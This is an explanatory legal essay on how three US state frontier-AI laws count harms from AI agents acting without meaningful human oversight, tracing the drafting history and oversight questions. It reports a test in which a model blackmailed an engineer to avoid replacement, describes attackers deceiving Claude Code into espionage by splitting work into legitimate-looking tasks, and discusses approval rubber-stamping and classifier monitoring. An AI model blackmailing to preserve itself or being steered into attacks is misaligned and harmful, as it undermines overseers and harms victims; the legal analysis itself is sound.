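# Counting harms from autonomous AI conduct with no human perpetrator

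## What the autonomous-conduct clause says and why it exists

An AI agent is a model with access to tools that can take a long series of actions by itself, such as running code, moving money, sending messages or operating equipment. If those actions kill people or destroy property, there may be nobody who chose them. The user may have set an unrelated task, and the developer may have trained the model to avoid this behavior. Criminal law normally separates murders from accidents by examining the person who did the killing, which is impossible when no person did it.

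California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. In nearly identical words, all three laws include some harms with no human perpetrator among the catastrophes they cover. Under this provision, the autonomous-conduct clause, a harm can count if a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) acted without meaningful human oversight and did something that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The clause's human-substitution test compares what the model did with what a human would be guilty of for doing the same.

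### The definition in SB 53

The autonomous-conduct clause is one of several parts of the definition of "catastrophic risk", the central term in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. The legal research site CounselStack reproduces the codified text.

The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes trivial dangers and those nobody could have anticipated. The Act's list of definitions includes neither "foreseeable" nor "material", so their exact scope depends on ordinary legal usage.

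The risk must be that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. The activity need not be the only cause, so other people and other failures can also contribute. The activities covered are development, storage, use and deployment of a frontier model. "Deploy" is defined as making a model available to third parties, so including development, storage and use covers a model that has never left the company that trained it.

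The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model". On a plain reading, ten thousand seemingly unrelated small thefts by copies of one model over a year would not together count as a catastrophe unless someone could show that they were one incident.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

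- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where that conduct is a cyberattack or else something that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be the crime of "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" (getting property by lying);
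- evading the control of its developer or user.

The autonomous-conduct clause covers cases where the model itself does the kind of thing a state would imprison a human for. The weapons item, by contrast, usually involves a human perpetrator who wanted the weapon and got help. The evasion-of-control item covers a model escaping the control of the people in charge of it, which it could do without committing what a prosecutor would recognize as a crime. Without the autonomous-conduct clause, a model that killed a hundred people while under the control of a user who was not watching might fall outside the definition.

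Every part of the clause requires the absence of human oversight, but the human-substitution test applies only to the four crimes, not to cyberattacks. The crime and the harm also need not match. Suppose a model locks a hospital network and demands payment, and more than 50 patients die while the systems are down. The conduct would be extortion if a human had done it, the deaths arise from the same incident, and the text does not appear to require that the model's conduct also amount to murder.

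The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing that September, adds that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. A model that cut a company's market value by a billion dollars would therefore not reach the threshold through that loss.

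### The crime is only a yardstick

Nobody stands trial under this clause. The statute uses the conditional "would constitute" because a model cannot legally commit murder, so a clause that counted harms only when a model "commits" murder would cover nothing. In New York, for example, criminal guilt requires at least "the performance by a person of conduct" that includes a voluntary act or a failure to act, according to Casemine's *N.Y. Penal Law § 15.10*. The same code, as published by the New York State Senate, defines an act as "a bodily movement". Software is not a person in that sense and has no body to move.

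Classifying a harm as catastrophic under SB 53 determines which risks a company must plan for and which events it must report. It is not an accusation that the developer committed the crime. The penalties in these laws are civil and apply to companies that fail to publish or report what they should, make misleading statements or break their own safety rules. Ordinary law still applies to any human who did wrong. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the state's current text, makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws.

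The structure of the definition suggests that the clause is tied to crimes in order to limit it to conduct that people already regard as gravely wrong, and to save drafters from writing a separate list of offenses for AI. Counting every harm above the casualty and dollar thresholds in which a frontier model had a part would have covered many industrial accidents and bad business decisions. This reading fits the Assembly committee's description of SB 53 as a whole as "much narrower" than SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A drawback of relying on crimes is that they are defined around human minds.

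### What makes something a crime

Most crimes have two elements. The conduct element, or *actus reus*, is what someone must do or cause, such as taking property or causing a death. The mental-state element, or *mens rea*, is the intention, awareness or carelessness that must go with it. California's Penal Code has required both since 1872. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 20* (2021) gives the rule as a "union, or joint operation of act and intent, or criminal negligence". New York allows some "strict liability" offenses, where the act alone is enough, but murder and theft are not ordinarily among them.

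The Model Penal Code is a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote for state legislatures. It reduced a jumble of older words for guilty minds, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", to four. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* sets them out from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. New York's versions, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 15.05*, are close to these. The concepts that matter for AI models are:

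- Intent: the person's conscious aim is to bring about the result or to do the act.
- Knowledge: the person is aware of what they are doing, or of the circumstances that make it criminal, whether or not they want the outcome.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it.
- Gross negligence: the person departs in an extreme way from reasonable care, whether or not they noticed the risk.

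Gross negligence is mainly a term from civil law. The closest term in New York's code is "criminal negligence", which FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law* defines as failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when the failure is a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take. Recklessness differs in that the person saw the risk and went ahead.

Suppose a maintenance worker closes a valve on a hospital's oxygen line and patients die. The worker may have wanted them dead, or may have known that the line fed an occupied ward and closed it anyway to finish a repair on time. The worker may have thought the line might well feed a ward and not bothered to find out, or may never have looked at a label that any competent fitter would have read. Or the label may have been wrong and the worker may have done everything properly. The act and the deaths are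 the same in every case, but the worker's guilt ranges from murder to none.

If an agent runs the building's systems and closes the valve, applying the human-substitution test means imagining a human doing what the agent did. The statute does not say which of those workers to imagine. If the imagined human shares only the model's outward actions, the test cannot be completed, because closing a valve is not by itself a crime. If the human also shares the model's aims and awareness, someone has to establish what those were, and whether a model has such things in a sense the law can use.

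New York's Penal Law may help here, because it defines "conduct" as an act or omission "and its accompanying mental state". If the word means the same in the state's AI law, the "conduct" attributed to the hypothetical human already includes a mental state, and the model's own mental state becomes part of the inquiry. But the Penal Law's definitions were written for that law. The AI law is part of the General Business Law, and its definitions do not include "conduct", so a court could read the word either way.

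### Where the clause is law

As of December 2026 the clause is in force in one state, and two more follow on January 1, 2027.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, Newsom had convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to carry out the group's June 2025 report.

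Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, objecting in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and that the amendments, which became law on March 27, 2026, aligned the Act with California's SB 53. The amended definition of catastrophic risk matches SB 53's nearly word for word, with the casualty threshold written out as "more than fifty people". The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. By mid-November 2026 the state had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

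Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the same definition and clause. The Act, including its incident reporting requirement, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor.

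Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, since the big developers operate in all three states. That is a fair description of the AI laws, but each state has its own criminal code, so the four crimes in the clause may be defined differently from state to state.

### Judging a risk in advance and an event afterwards

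The definition of catastrophic risk has two jobs, and the autonomous-conduct clause works differently in each.

The clause first applies before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing their procedures "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company doing this for an unreleased model has no victims or particular act to examine, so it has to judge what the model could do if left alone and how likely that is. For this purpose, the four crimes can serve as rough categories. A tester can put the model in a simulated office and watch whether it resorts to threats to get its way, without settling whether a jury would convict a human of extortion on the same facts. The tester still needs a rough idea of what separates a theft from a mistake.

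The second job comes after a harm. All three laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state, and their definitions of the term include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Somebody then has to work out what the model did in that particular event, whether any human was supervising it, and whether the elements of a particular crime would be met. Approximate answers are harder to defend here. The developer also has to make the first assessment itself, within days, and may not want to find that the event counts.

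Read literally, the wording of this second use excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, however many people it kills. A catastrophic risk must exist before it can materialize, and the definition covers only risks that were foreseeable and material. Such a disaster might still be reportable as a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", a separate kind of critical safety incident that requires neither a crime nor 50 victims. The gap is probably small in practice, because a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a model killing people on its own when the legislature had described that possibility in the statute.

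### Questions the wording leaves open

- Earlier bills referred to crimes in general. How did legislators arrive at these four?
- How much human involvement is "meaningful"? A person who approves hundreds of an agent's actions an hour without reading them is present, but perhaps not supervising.
- Has older law ever had to judge an act as if somebody else had committed it, and how did it handle the differences between the real actor and the imagined one?
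- What could intent, recklessness or gross negligence amount to in a model?
- If a model can have such states, what evidence would show that it meant or foresaw a harm?
- Do murder, assault, extortion and theft cover the same conduct in California, New York and Illinois?
- When do the cyberattack and evasion-of-control routes make the question of crime unnecessary?
- Does it count if an agent destroys a billion dollars' worth of data by mistake?
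- If several models from different developers each contribute a step, which of them engaged in the conduct?
- And once a harm does count, what must the developer do, and what can the state do if it doesn't?

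## How the wording moved from any crime to four named crimes

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, and the human-substitution test was already in SB 1047 by the spring of 2024. The test remained over the next year and a half, but the set of crimes it covered kept changing. An early draft covered the whole Penal Code. Later drafts narrowed this to serious felonies, widened it to any crime that requires a sufficiently culpable state of mind, and finally narrowed it to murder, assault, extortion and theft. Legislators gave few reasons for these changes, and the reasons were mostly general.

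### SB 1047 in 2024

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) referred to the whole Penal Code instead of naming crimes. It covered at least $500 million of damage by a model that acted autonomously in a way that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the previous draft, paraphrased the clause as conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human". This paraphrase is slightly too broad, because California keeps many crimes outside the Penal Code. Most drug offenses and many pollution crimes, for example, are in the Health and Safety Code.

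The April wording covered any Penal Code offense, even a petty one, if the damage was large enough. Deaths did not count under this clause. A model that killed a thousand people without destroying much property could have been covered only by a catch-all for other threats of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be one that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that this could exclude the kind of case the clause was meant to cover. Its staff gave the example, in *SB 1047* (2024), of an autonomous robot that "goes on a stabbing spree". The bill might not cover the robot, since its creator could have stabbed people just as easily with a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information easily found elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the exemption accordingly.

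By then the clause had also changed. The June 5 draft referred to a hypothetical human acting "with the necessary mental state" and required the conduct to cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property. The committee proposed replacing this with conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". It also added mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million.

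The phrase about mental state matters because it nearly specifies which human to imagine. Its most natural reading is that the imagined human has whatever guilty mind the crime requires, so only the model's outward conduct remains to be proved. No later version of the clause contains the phrase.

California's Penal Code lists which felonies count as "serious" and which count as "violent", mainly for sentencing repeat offenders. The lists include murder, voluntary manslaughter, arson, kidnapping and robbery, but leave out most theft and fraud. If the drafters meant those lists, a model that stole a billion dollars from bank accounts would not have met the test, although the catch-all might still have applied. The committee did not discuss this effect. It described the remaining wording changes only as updates to "clarify the bill's scope and requirements".

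The final version moved back from four named crimes toward any crime. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it in late August, required the conduct to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. If a human did the same thing, it also had to be a Penal Code crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime. This version replaced the word "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

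This change brought theft, fraud and vandalism back in. It kept out strict-liability offenses and crimes that require only ordinary carelessness, such as California's lesser form of vehicular manslaughter. The legislature did not explain the change in the bill's findings. One plausible motive is that filtering by mental state removes technical offenses but keeps the large property crimes.

Solicitation means asking someone else to commit a crime, and aiding and abetting means helping them do it. Adding these terms made explicit that the clause could cover a model that recruited or helped a human criminal. SB 53 later dropped both, but this may have changed little. Under California law, a person who aids or encourages a murder is normally guilty of the murder itself, so a model that did the same could still meet a test that mentions only murder. The change clearly excludes solicitation that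 does not lead to the crime, but that would not have killed anyone.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he criticized the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. His objections did not depend on which crimes the clause covered.

### SB 53 in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the Senate amended it in February and March, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The March 27 version had nearly the same list of mental states as SB 1047, including solicitation and aiding and abetting. The thresholds were now more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

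At this stage, the bill mostly protected whistleblowers, and the definition determined which dangers an employee could report without fear of retaliation. A broad clause placed relatively little burden on developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no timely opposition to the bill before its April hearing.

By July the bill also required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, so the definition affected more of what companies had to do. The July 8 draft dropped the general reference to crimes with a guilty mind and instead listed "extortion, theft, including theft by deception, or a serious or violent felony". This appears to repair the June 2024 wording by keeping the same category of felonies and naming the main property crimes it leaves out. That is an inference from the text, since the committee analysis does not explain the choice.

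Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition vague and thought it covered hypothetical scenarios that might not reflect what AI can do. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups jointly argued that it covered dangers that ordinary software already poses, including crimes committed with "limited human intervention". These groups wanted companies' safety plans to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, among other things.

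The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to the claim that none of this was new by arguing that frontier models can act with little or no human prompting, and so could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not. Its analysis also described a test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee used the test as an example of models evading oversight and did not connect it to the clause's inclusion of extortion, but the test shows why a legislature might hesitate to remove extortion.

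At the July 16 hearing, Wiener accepted amendments that added murder and assault to the clause. The same amendments lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and replaced "theft by deception" with "theft by false pretense", the usual term in California law. The committee described all of them as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". That description fits the new theft wording, but adding two violent crimes was a substantive change, and the committee gave no separate reason for it.

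The general category of serious or violent felonies was gone by the September 5 draft at the latest. Murder and assault probably replaced it, since murder was already a serious felony and would hardly have needed to be named alongside the category. This produced the list of named crimes that became law. The September draft also changed "limited" human intervention to "no meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision.

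There is at least a general explanation for this last round. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill, including its definitions, "to address opposition concerns". The final text contains the exclusions the Chamber of Commerce requested for publicly available information, for harms to which the model did not materially contribute, and for lawful federal activity. The chamber also objected to including blackmail and theft by deception, but both remain in the clause, as extortion and theft by false pretense.

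### New York's switch

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. The act counted conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence under New York's penal law, wording that California had begun to move away from.

In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the article that the first version had created and replaced it with one that lists California's four crimes in California's words. The known reason is a general one, to align the two states' laws. Hochul's complaint that the first version was too unspecific would also be a reason to prefer a short list to a whole code, but she was complaining about the bill's duties in general.

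The switch made California's choice of crimes more consequential. Legislators had arrived at the list while negotiating California's bill, but it now defined the covered crimes in New York as well, and Illinois copied it in SB 315 that July.

### What each wording would have covered

The table applies five of the wordings to California law, assuming that the harm was large enough, that no human was supervising the model, and that "serious or violent felony" refers to the Penal Code's lists. The August 2024 column also describes SB 53 as it stood in March 2025 and the original RAISE Act, with New York's penal law in place of California's for the latter.

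| Harm | April 2024: any Penal Code violation | June 2024: serious or violent felony | August 2024: crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | July 8, 2025: extortion, theft, or serious or violent felony | Final: murder, assault, extortion or theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | Yes | Voluntary only | Yes, unless ordinary negligence is enough for the crime | Voluntary only | Not by name; some cases as assault |
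| Arson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as murder or assault, if it harms people |
| Vandalism | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Computer sabotage | Yes | Only as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Yes | As a cyberattack | As a cyberattack |
| Fraud | If in the Penal Code | No | If in the Penal Code | If it takes property by deception | If it takes property by false pretense |
| Kidnapping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by name; some cases as assault |
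| Environmental crime | A few offenses | No | A few offenses | No | No |
| Strict-liability offenses | If in the Penal Code | No | No | No | No |

Some of the gaps in the last column are smaller than they look. A human who deliberately set fire to an occupied building and killed people could be guilty of murder, so the absence of arson from the list would not matter if a model did the same. Kidnapping more than 50 people without assaulting any of them is hard to imagine, and the clause would also require them to die or suffer serious injury.

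The four named crimes leave a gap because none of them covers destroying property, although the definition of catastrophic risk counts more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Theft and extortion involve taking property. Suppose a company gives an agent control of a fuel depot, and the agent deliberately starts a fire that destroys $2 billion of fuel and equipment but hurts nobody. A human who did that would be guilty of arson. The agent's conduct is not theft or extortion, and it may not be a cyberattack either, since the company had given the agent the access it used. Unless the agent also evaded its user's control, the fire appears to fall outside the definition. It would have counted under both the August 2024 wording and the draft of July 8, 2025.

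SB 1047's definition of critical harm also ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which could cover harm from a crime the definition didn't name. The current laws have no such catch-all, so leaving a crime off SB 53's list is more serious.

### Open reference or closed list

The argument for covering any crime is that people know little about what an autonomous model might do, so a legislature that names specific crimes has to guess which ones will matter. Referring to the whole penal code avoids that guess, because the code contains well over a century of decisions about what people must not do.

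The crime test works alongside the items on weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control, which cover much of what experts worry about most, and murder and assault cover most deliberate violence. This is a good defense of the list for harms to people, but a weaker one for harms to property, as the fuel depot shows.

The coverage of an open reference also changes as the criminal law changes. California's Supreme Court held in *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948) that a general reference to a body of law normally includes later changes to that law, while a specific reference to another statute adopts that statute as it stood at the time of the reference. If the legislature created a new crime, such as sabotaging an automated factory, an open reference would cover it without any amendment to the AI law. The closed list would not, although courts might still read "theft" or "assault" in line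 with later changes to those crimes.

The objection to automatic updating is that legislators could change the AI law without thinking about AI. A legislature might create an offense to deal with a local nuisance and so change what the largest AI companies must test for. The effect would also differ from state to state, which would undo some of the uniformity that New York sought by adopting California's text. The names of the four crimes work fairly well in other states, but "serious or violent felony" does not because it depends on lists in one state's code.

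Supporters of a closed list mainly argue that it gives developers notice of which crimes count. A developer has to assess its model before release, and after an incident it has only 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York, to report. Checking an event against four crimes is much easier than checking it against a whole criminal code, and testers can build scenarios around four crimes in advance.

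The list provides less certainty than its length suggests. It tells a developer which crimes to consider but, unlike the August 2024 wording, does not mention mental states. A developer that knows "murder" is on the list still has to decide what would make a model's conduct murder. Fair warning matters less here than when someone may go to prison, because this clause convicts nobody. It still matters, though, since a company can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an event that it did not realize was covered.

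The list also keeps out trivial crimes, so that a company does not have to treat a minor violation as a catastrophe. But the thresholds already exclude most of these, since an offense that kills 51 people is not trivial, whatever its usual penalty. The worry is reasonable only where a technical offense happens to precede an enormous accident, and the requirement of intent, recklessness or gross negligence had already excluded many of those cases.

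On balance, the closed list makes it easier to test models in advance and is easier for other states to copy. These are considerable advantages in laws that mainly require companies to plan and report, but they do not depend on the list having only four crimes. Adding arson and vandalism would close the largest gap and give developers six crimes to check instead of four.

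## When conduct has no meaningful human oversight

The autonomous-conduct clause covers the four crimes only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". None of the three state laws defines these words. If a human was properly in charge of what the model did, the harm can count only through the weapons or evasion-of-control items.

### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

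The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in 2024 covered a model acting with "limited" oversight, intervention or supervision. That standard was easy to meet, because people use agents largely to avoid watching them. Someone who checked on an agent once an hour would have provided limited oversight, so a harm between checks could have counted. Under SB 53, the same harm falls outside the clause if the checks are meaningful.

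The new wording also changes how the three nouns fit together. A list after "no" normally means that every item is absent. Read that way, SB 53's clause applies only when meaningful oversight, meaningful intervention and meaningful supervision are all absent. The earlier phrase, "limited oversight, intervention, or supervision", was looser. A court could have applied it to conduct that a person watched closely but had little power to intervene in.

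If SB 53 were satisfied whenever oversight, intervention or supervision was missing, a harm could count despite nearly perfect oversight. Suppose an engineer watches everything an agent does, understands it and lets it continue. Any resulting harm would count because the engineer never intervened. It is hard to see why legislators would have included "oversight" and "supervision" if neither could make a difference.

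New York's original RAISE Act had this problem because it used only one noun. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* covers a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention", and on a literal reading the watching engineer has not intervened. New York adopted California's wording in 2026, which probably put that case outside the clause. Commentators tend to treat the nouns as interchangeable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) shortens SB 53's phrase to "without meaningful human oversight", while Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shortens it to "without meaningful human intervention", so the engineer's case would be decided differently under each summary.

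The phrase describes the model's conduct, so the test is whether anyone oversaw the conduct that led to the harm. Reviewing an agent's spreadsheet in the morning doesn't count as overseeing a bank transfer it made that afternoon. The clause doesn't specify whose oversight counts, so a user, an employer or the developer's monitoring staff could each provide it.

### Definitions in other laws

California's privacy regulations define a similar idea. They place duties on businesses that let technology make significant decisions about people "without human involvement". To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A court could borrow this test for SB 53, but nothing requires it to. The test also fits a single decision,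 such as whether to hire someone, better than the hundreds of small actions an agent may take.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a system classed as high-risk be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as trusting AI output too much.

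Article 14's requirements concern how companies design systems and what a person is able to do, while SB 53's condition depends on what people actually did. A system could have clear displays and a good stop button and still cause a disaster while nobody was at the screen. But a person who cannot understand an agent or stop it is not meaningfully overseeing it, so Article 14 is more useful for ruling out oversight than for proving it.

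### Five degrees of supervision

Suppose an agent that handles a bank's payments moves more than a billion dollars of customers' money into accounts it controls, and that a human who did this would be guilty of theft. Whether the theft meets the oversight condition depends on what the bank's staff were doing.

If a clerk reads and approves every transfer, the condition is probably not met, because the clerk understands the transfers and can refuse them. The argument for counting the theft anyway is that a series of innocent-looking steps can hide a crime. If the clerk sees 400 ordinary payments with no sign that the accounts belong together, or if the agent describes the payments falsely, the oversight is hard to call meaningful because the clerk lacks the information needed to recognize the theft.

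Now suppose the clerk approves transfers in bulk without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

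Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing human approval. But even if people refused three times as often when doing their own work, they would approve most of the dangerous commands.

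The theft in the bulk-approval case should probably count. "Meaningful" has to exclude some kinds of human presence, and approval by reflex is the most obvious candidate. The clerk's approval would also fail California's privacy test, because the clerk reviews and analyzes nothing. The best argument against counting the theft is that the clerk had the information and the power to stop it, which makes this look like an ordinary human failure. It is also hard to prove afterwards that someone didn't read what they approved.

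The case of a supervisor who could intervene but is asleep is realistic. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. The engineers do supervise the work the agents hand in, but a morning review cannot stop a transfer made at 3 a.m.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. Its data gives this some support, as it suggests that some people who stop approving actions still watch the agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of work between stops), compared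 with 5% for new users.

A sleeping supervisor is not overseeing the agent under Anthropic's standard, so the theft should count. An alarm that woke the supervisor in time to intervene could change that. Even a supervisor who is awake may not provide meaningful oversight if the agent finishes the transfers before anyone can react.

At the start of 2026, long unattended runs were still rare in Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, before falling somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These figures cover one company's product and predate a large change in how it works.

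That change, in August 2026, made supervision by another AI system the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the commands that testers were asked to approve. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

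The statute requires *human* oversight, so a classifier doesn't count, while a human check might, even though the classifier works better. This is less perverse than it seems, because the clause identifies harms where no human was in charge rather than ranking safety measures, and a company breaks no rule by relying on a good classifier. One could argue that humans are still involved, since people designed the classifier and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But that fallback brings in a human only after the classifier has blocked something, and if an agent causes a disaster, it will probably be through an action the classifier allowed.

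The clearest case for counting the theft is a manager who sets a goal and leaves. If the goal was to manage the bank's cash better, no human chose the theft or was there to notice it. Precise instructions make this less clear. A manager who tells the agent to send a particular sum to a particular account has made the decision, and the agent only carries it out. (An unattended agent may also cause the loss by mistake, in which case its conduct may not resemble a crime at all.)

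Anthropic's February data also covers agents that other companies have built on its models, and 73% of these agents' individual actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which probably include more tasks that could do serious damage. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions from a partial view of each system, and "in some way" could include someone who approves everything. The share with meaningful oversight is therefore likely lower, though some companies may have reviewers whom Anthropic can't see.

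### When a human wants the harm

The clause doesn't mention whether a human intended the harm, so it may cover some harms that have a human perpetrator. If a criminal tells an agent to steal from a bank's customers and then leaves it unsupervised, the clause appears to cover the theft. It appears to exclude an equally large theft in which the criminal directs every transfer.

SB 1047 offers some evidence that conduct can fall under the clause even when a user requested it. The bill separately defined safety incidents that developers had to report, and one kind involved a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The drafters excluded requested behavior there, but not in the critical-harm clause that became SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause. A practical reason to include requested conduct is that this clause is the only part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic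 risk that mentions cyberattacks, and most cyberattacks have a human attacker. The counterargument is that choosing a victim and giving the order are forms of control, so it is strange to call the attack unsupervised.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive security testing and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

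The attackers made the main decisions themselves. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. They made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the case. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

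Anthropic reported no deaths or billion-dollar losses, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the campaign is useful only as a test case for the oversight condition. It would easily have met SB 1047's version of that condition, since Anthropic describes "minimal human oversight", but the campaign as a whole probably doesn't meet SB 53's. The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work the model did, not how much control the attackers had. A gang leader who picks the house, approves the break-in and chooses what to steal has supervised the burglary without carrying anything. The attackers also had to check the model's results carefully, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

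The answer could change if the harm happened between two points where humans made decisions. Suppose the agent had crashed a hospital's systems while testing stolen passwords, and patients had died. Humans supervised the campaign as a whole, but nobody supervised the crash. The statute doesn't settle whether the relevant conduct is the campaign or the crash, but the crash seems the better reading because the definition concerns harm from a single incident.

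If a criminal supervised the model closely, the harm would fall outside SB 53's clause, an odd result that the EU's wording would avoid. Under Article 14, as DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces it, human oversight is meant to remove or reduce dangers to people's health, safety and basic rights. An attacker's supervision has the opposite aim. A court could read "meaningful" in SB 53 the same way, but it would be inferring a lot from one adjective, and the clause would then also cover crimes in which a human directed every step and the model was little more than a tool.

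### Adding a nominal overseer

A developer might try to avoid the clause by adding a human who does very little. It could have its product ask for approval before every action, or pay someone to watch a dashboard of ten thousand agents, then argue that any harm happened under human supervision.

The objection that such oversight isn't meaningful works against blatant shams. Nobody can follow ten thousand agents at once, and after Anthropic's experiment it would be hard to argue that a stream of permission requests is enough by itself. The objection works less well when a trained employee reviews one action in fifty, because the statute sets no minimum. California's privacy regulations, by contrast, require companies that want to avoid the rules on automated decisions to give their reviewers training, an active role and real authority. According to National Law Review, this will probably often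 mean using relatively senior people.

The developer also makes the first judgment about its own incident. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the words "foreseeable" and "material" give companies flexibility. The word "meaningful" gives them more, because a company that doesn't want to report could point to its reviewer, and the state would then have to show that the review was inadequate.

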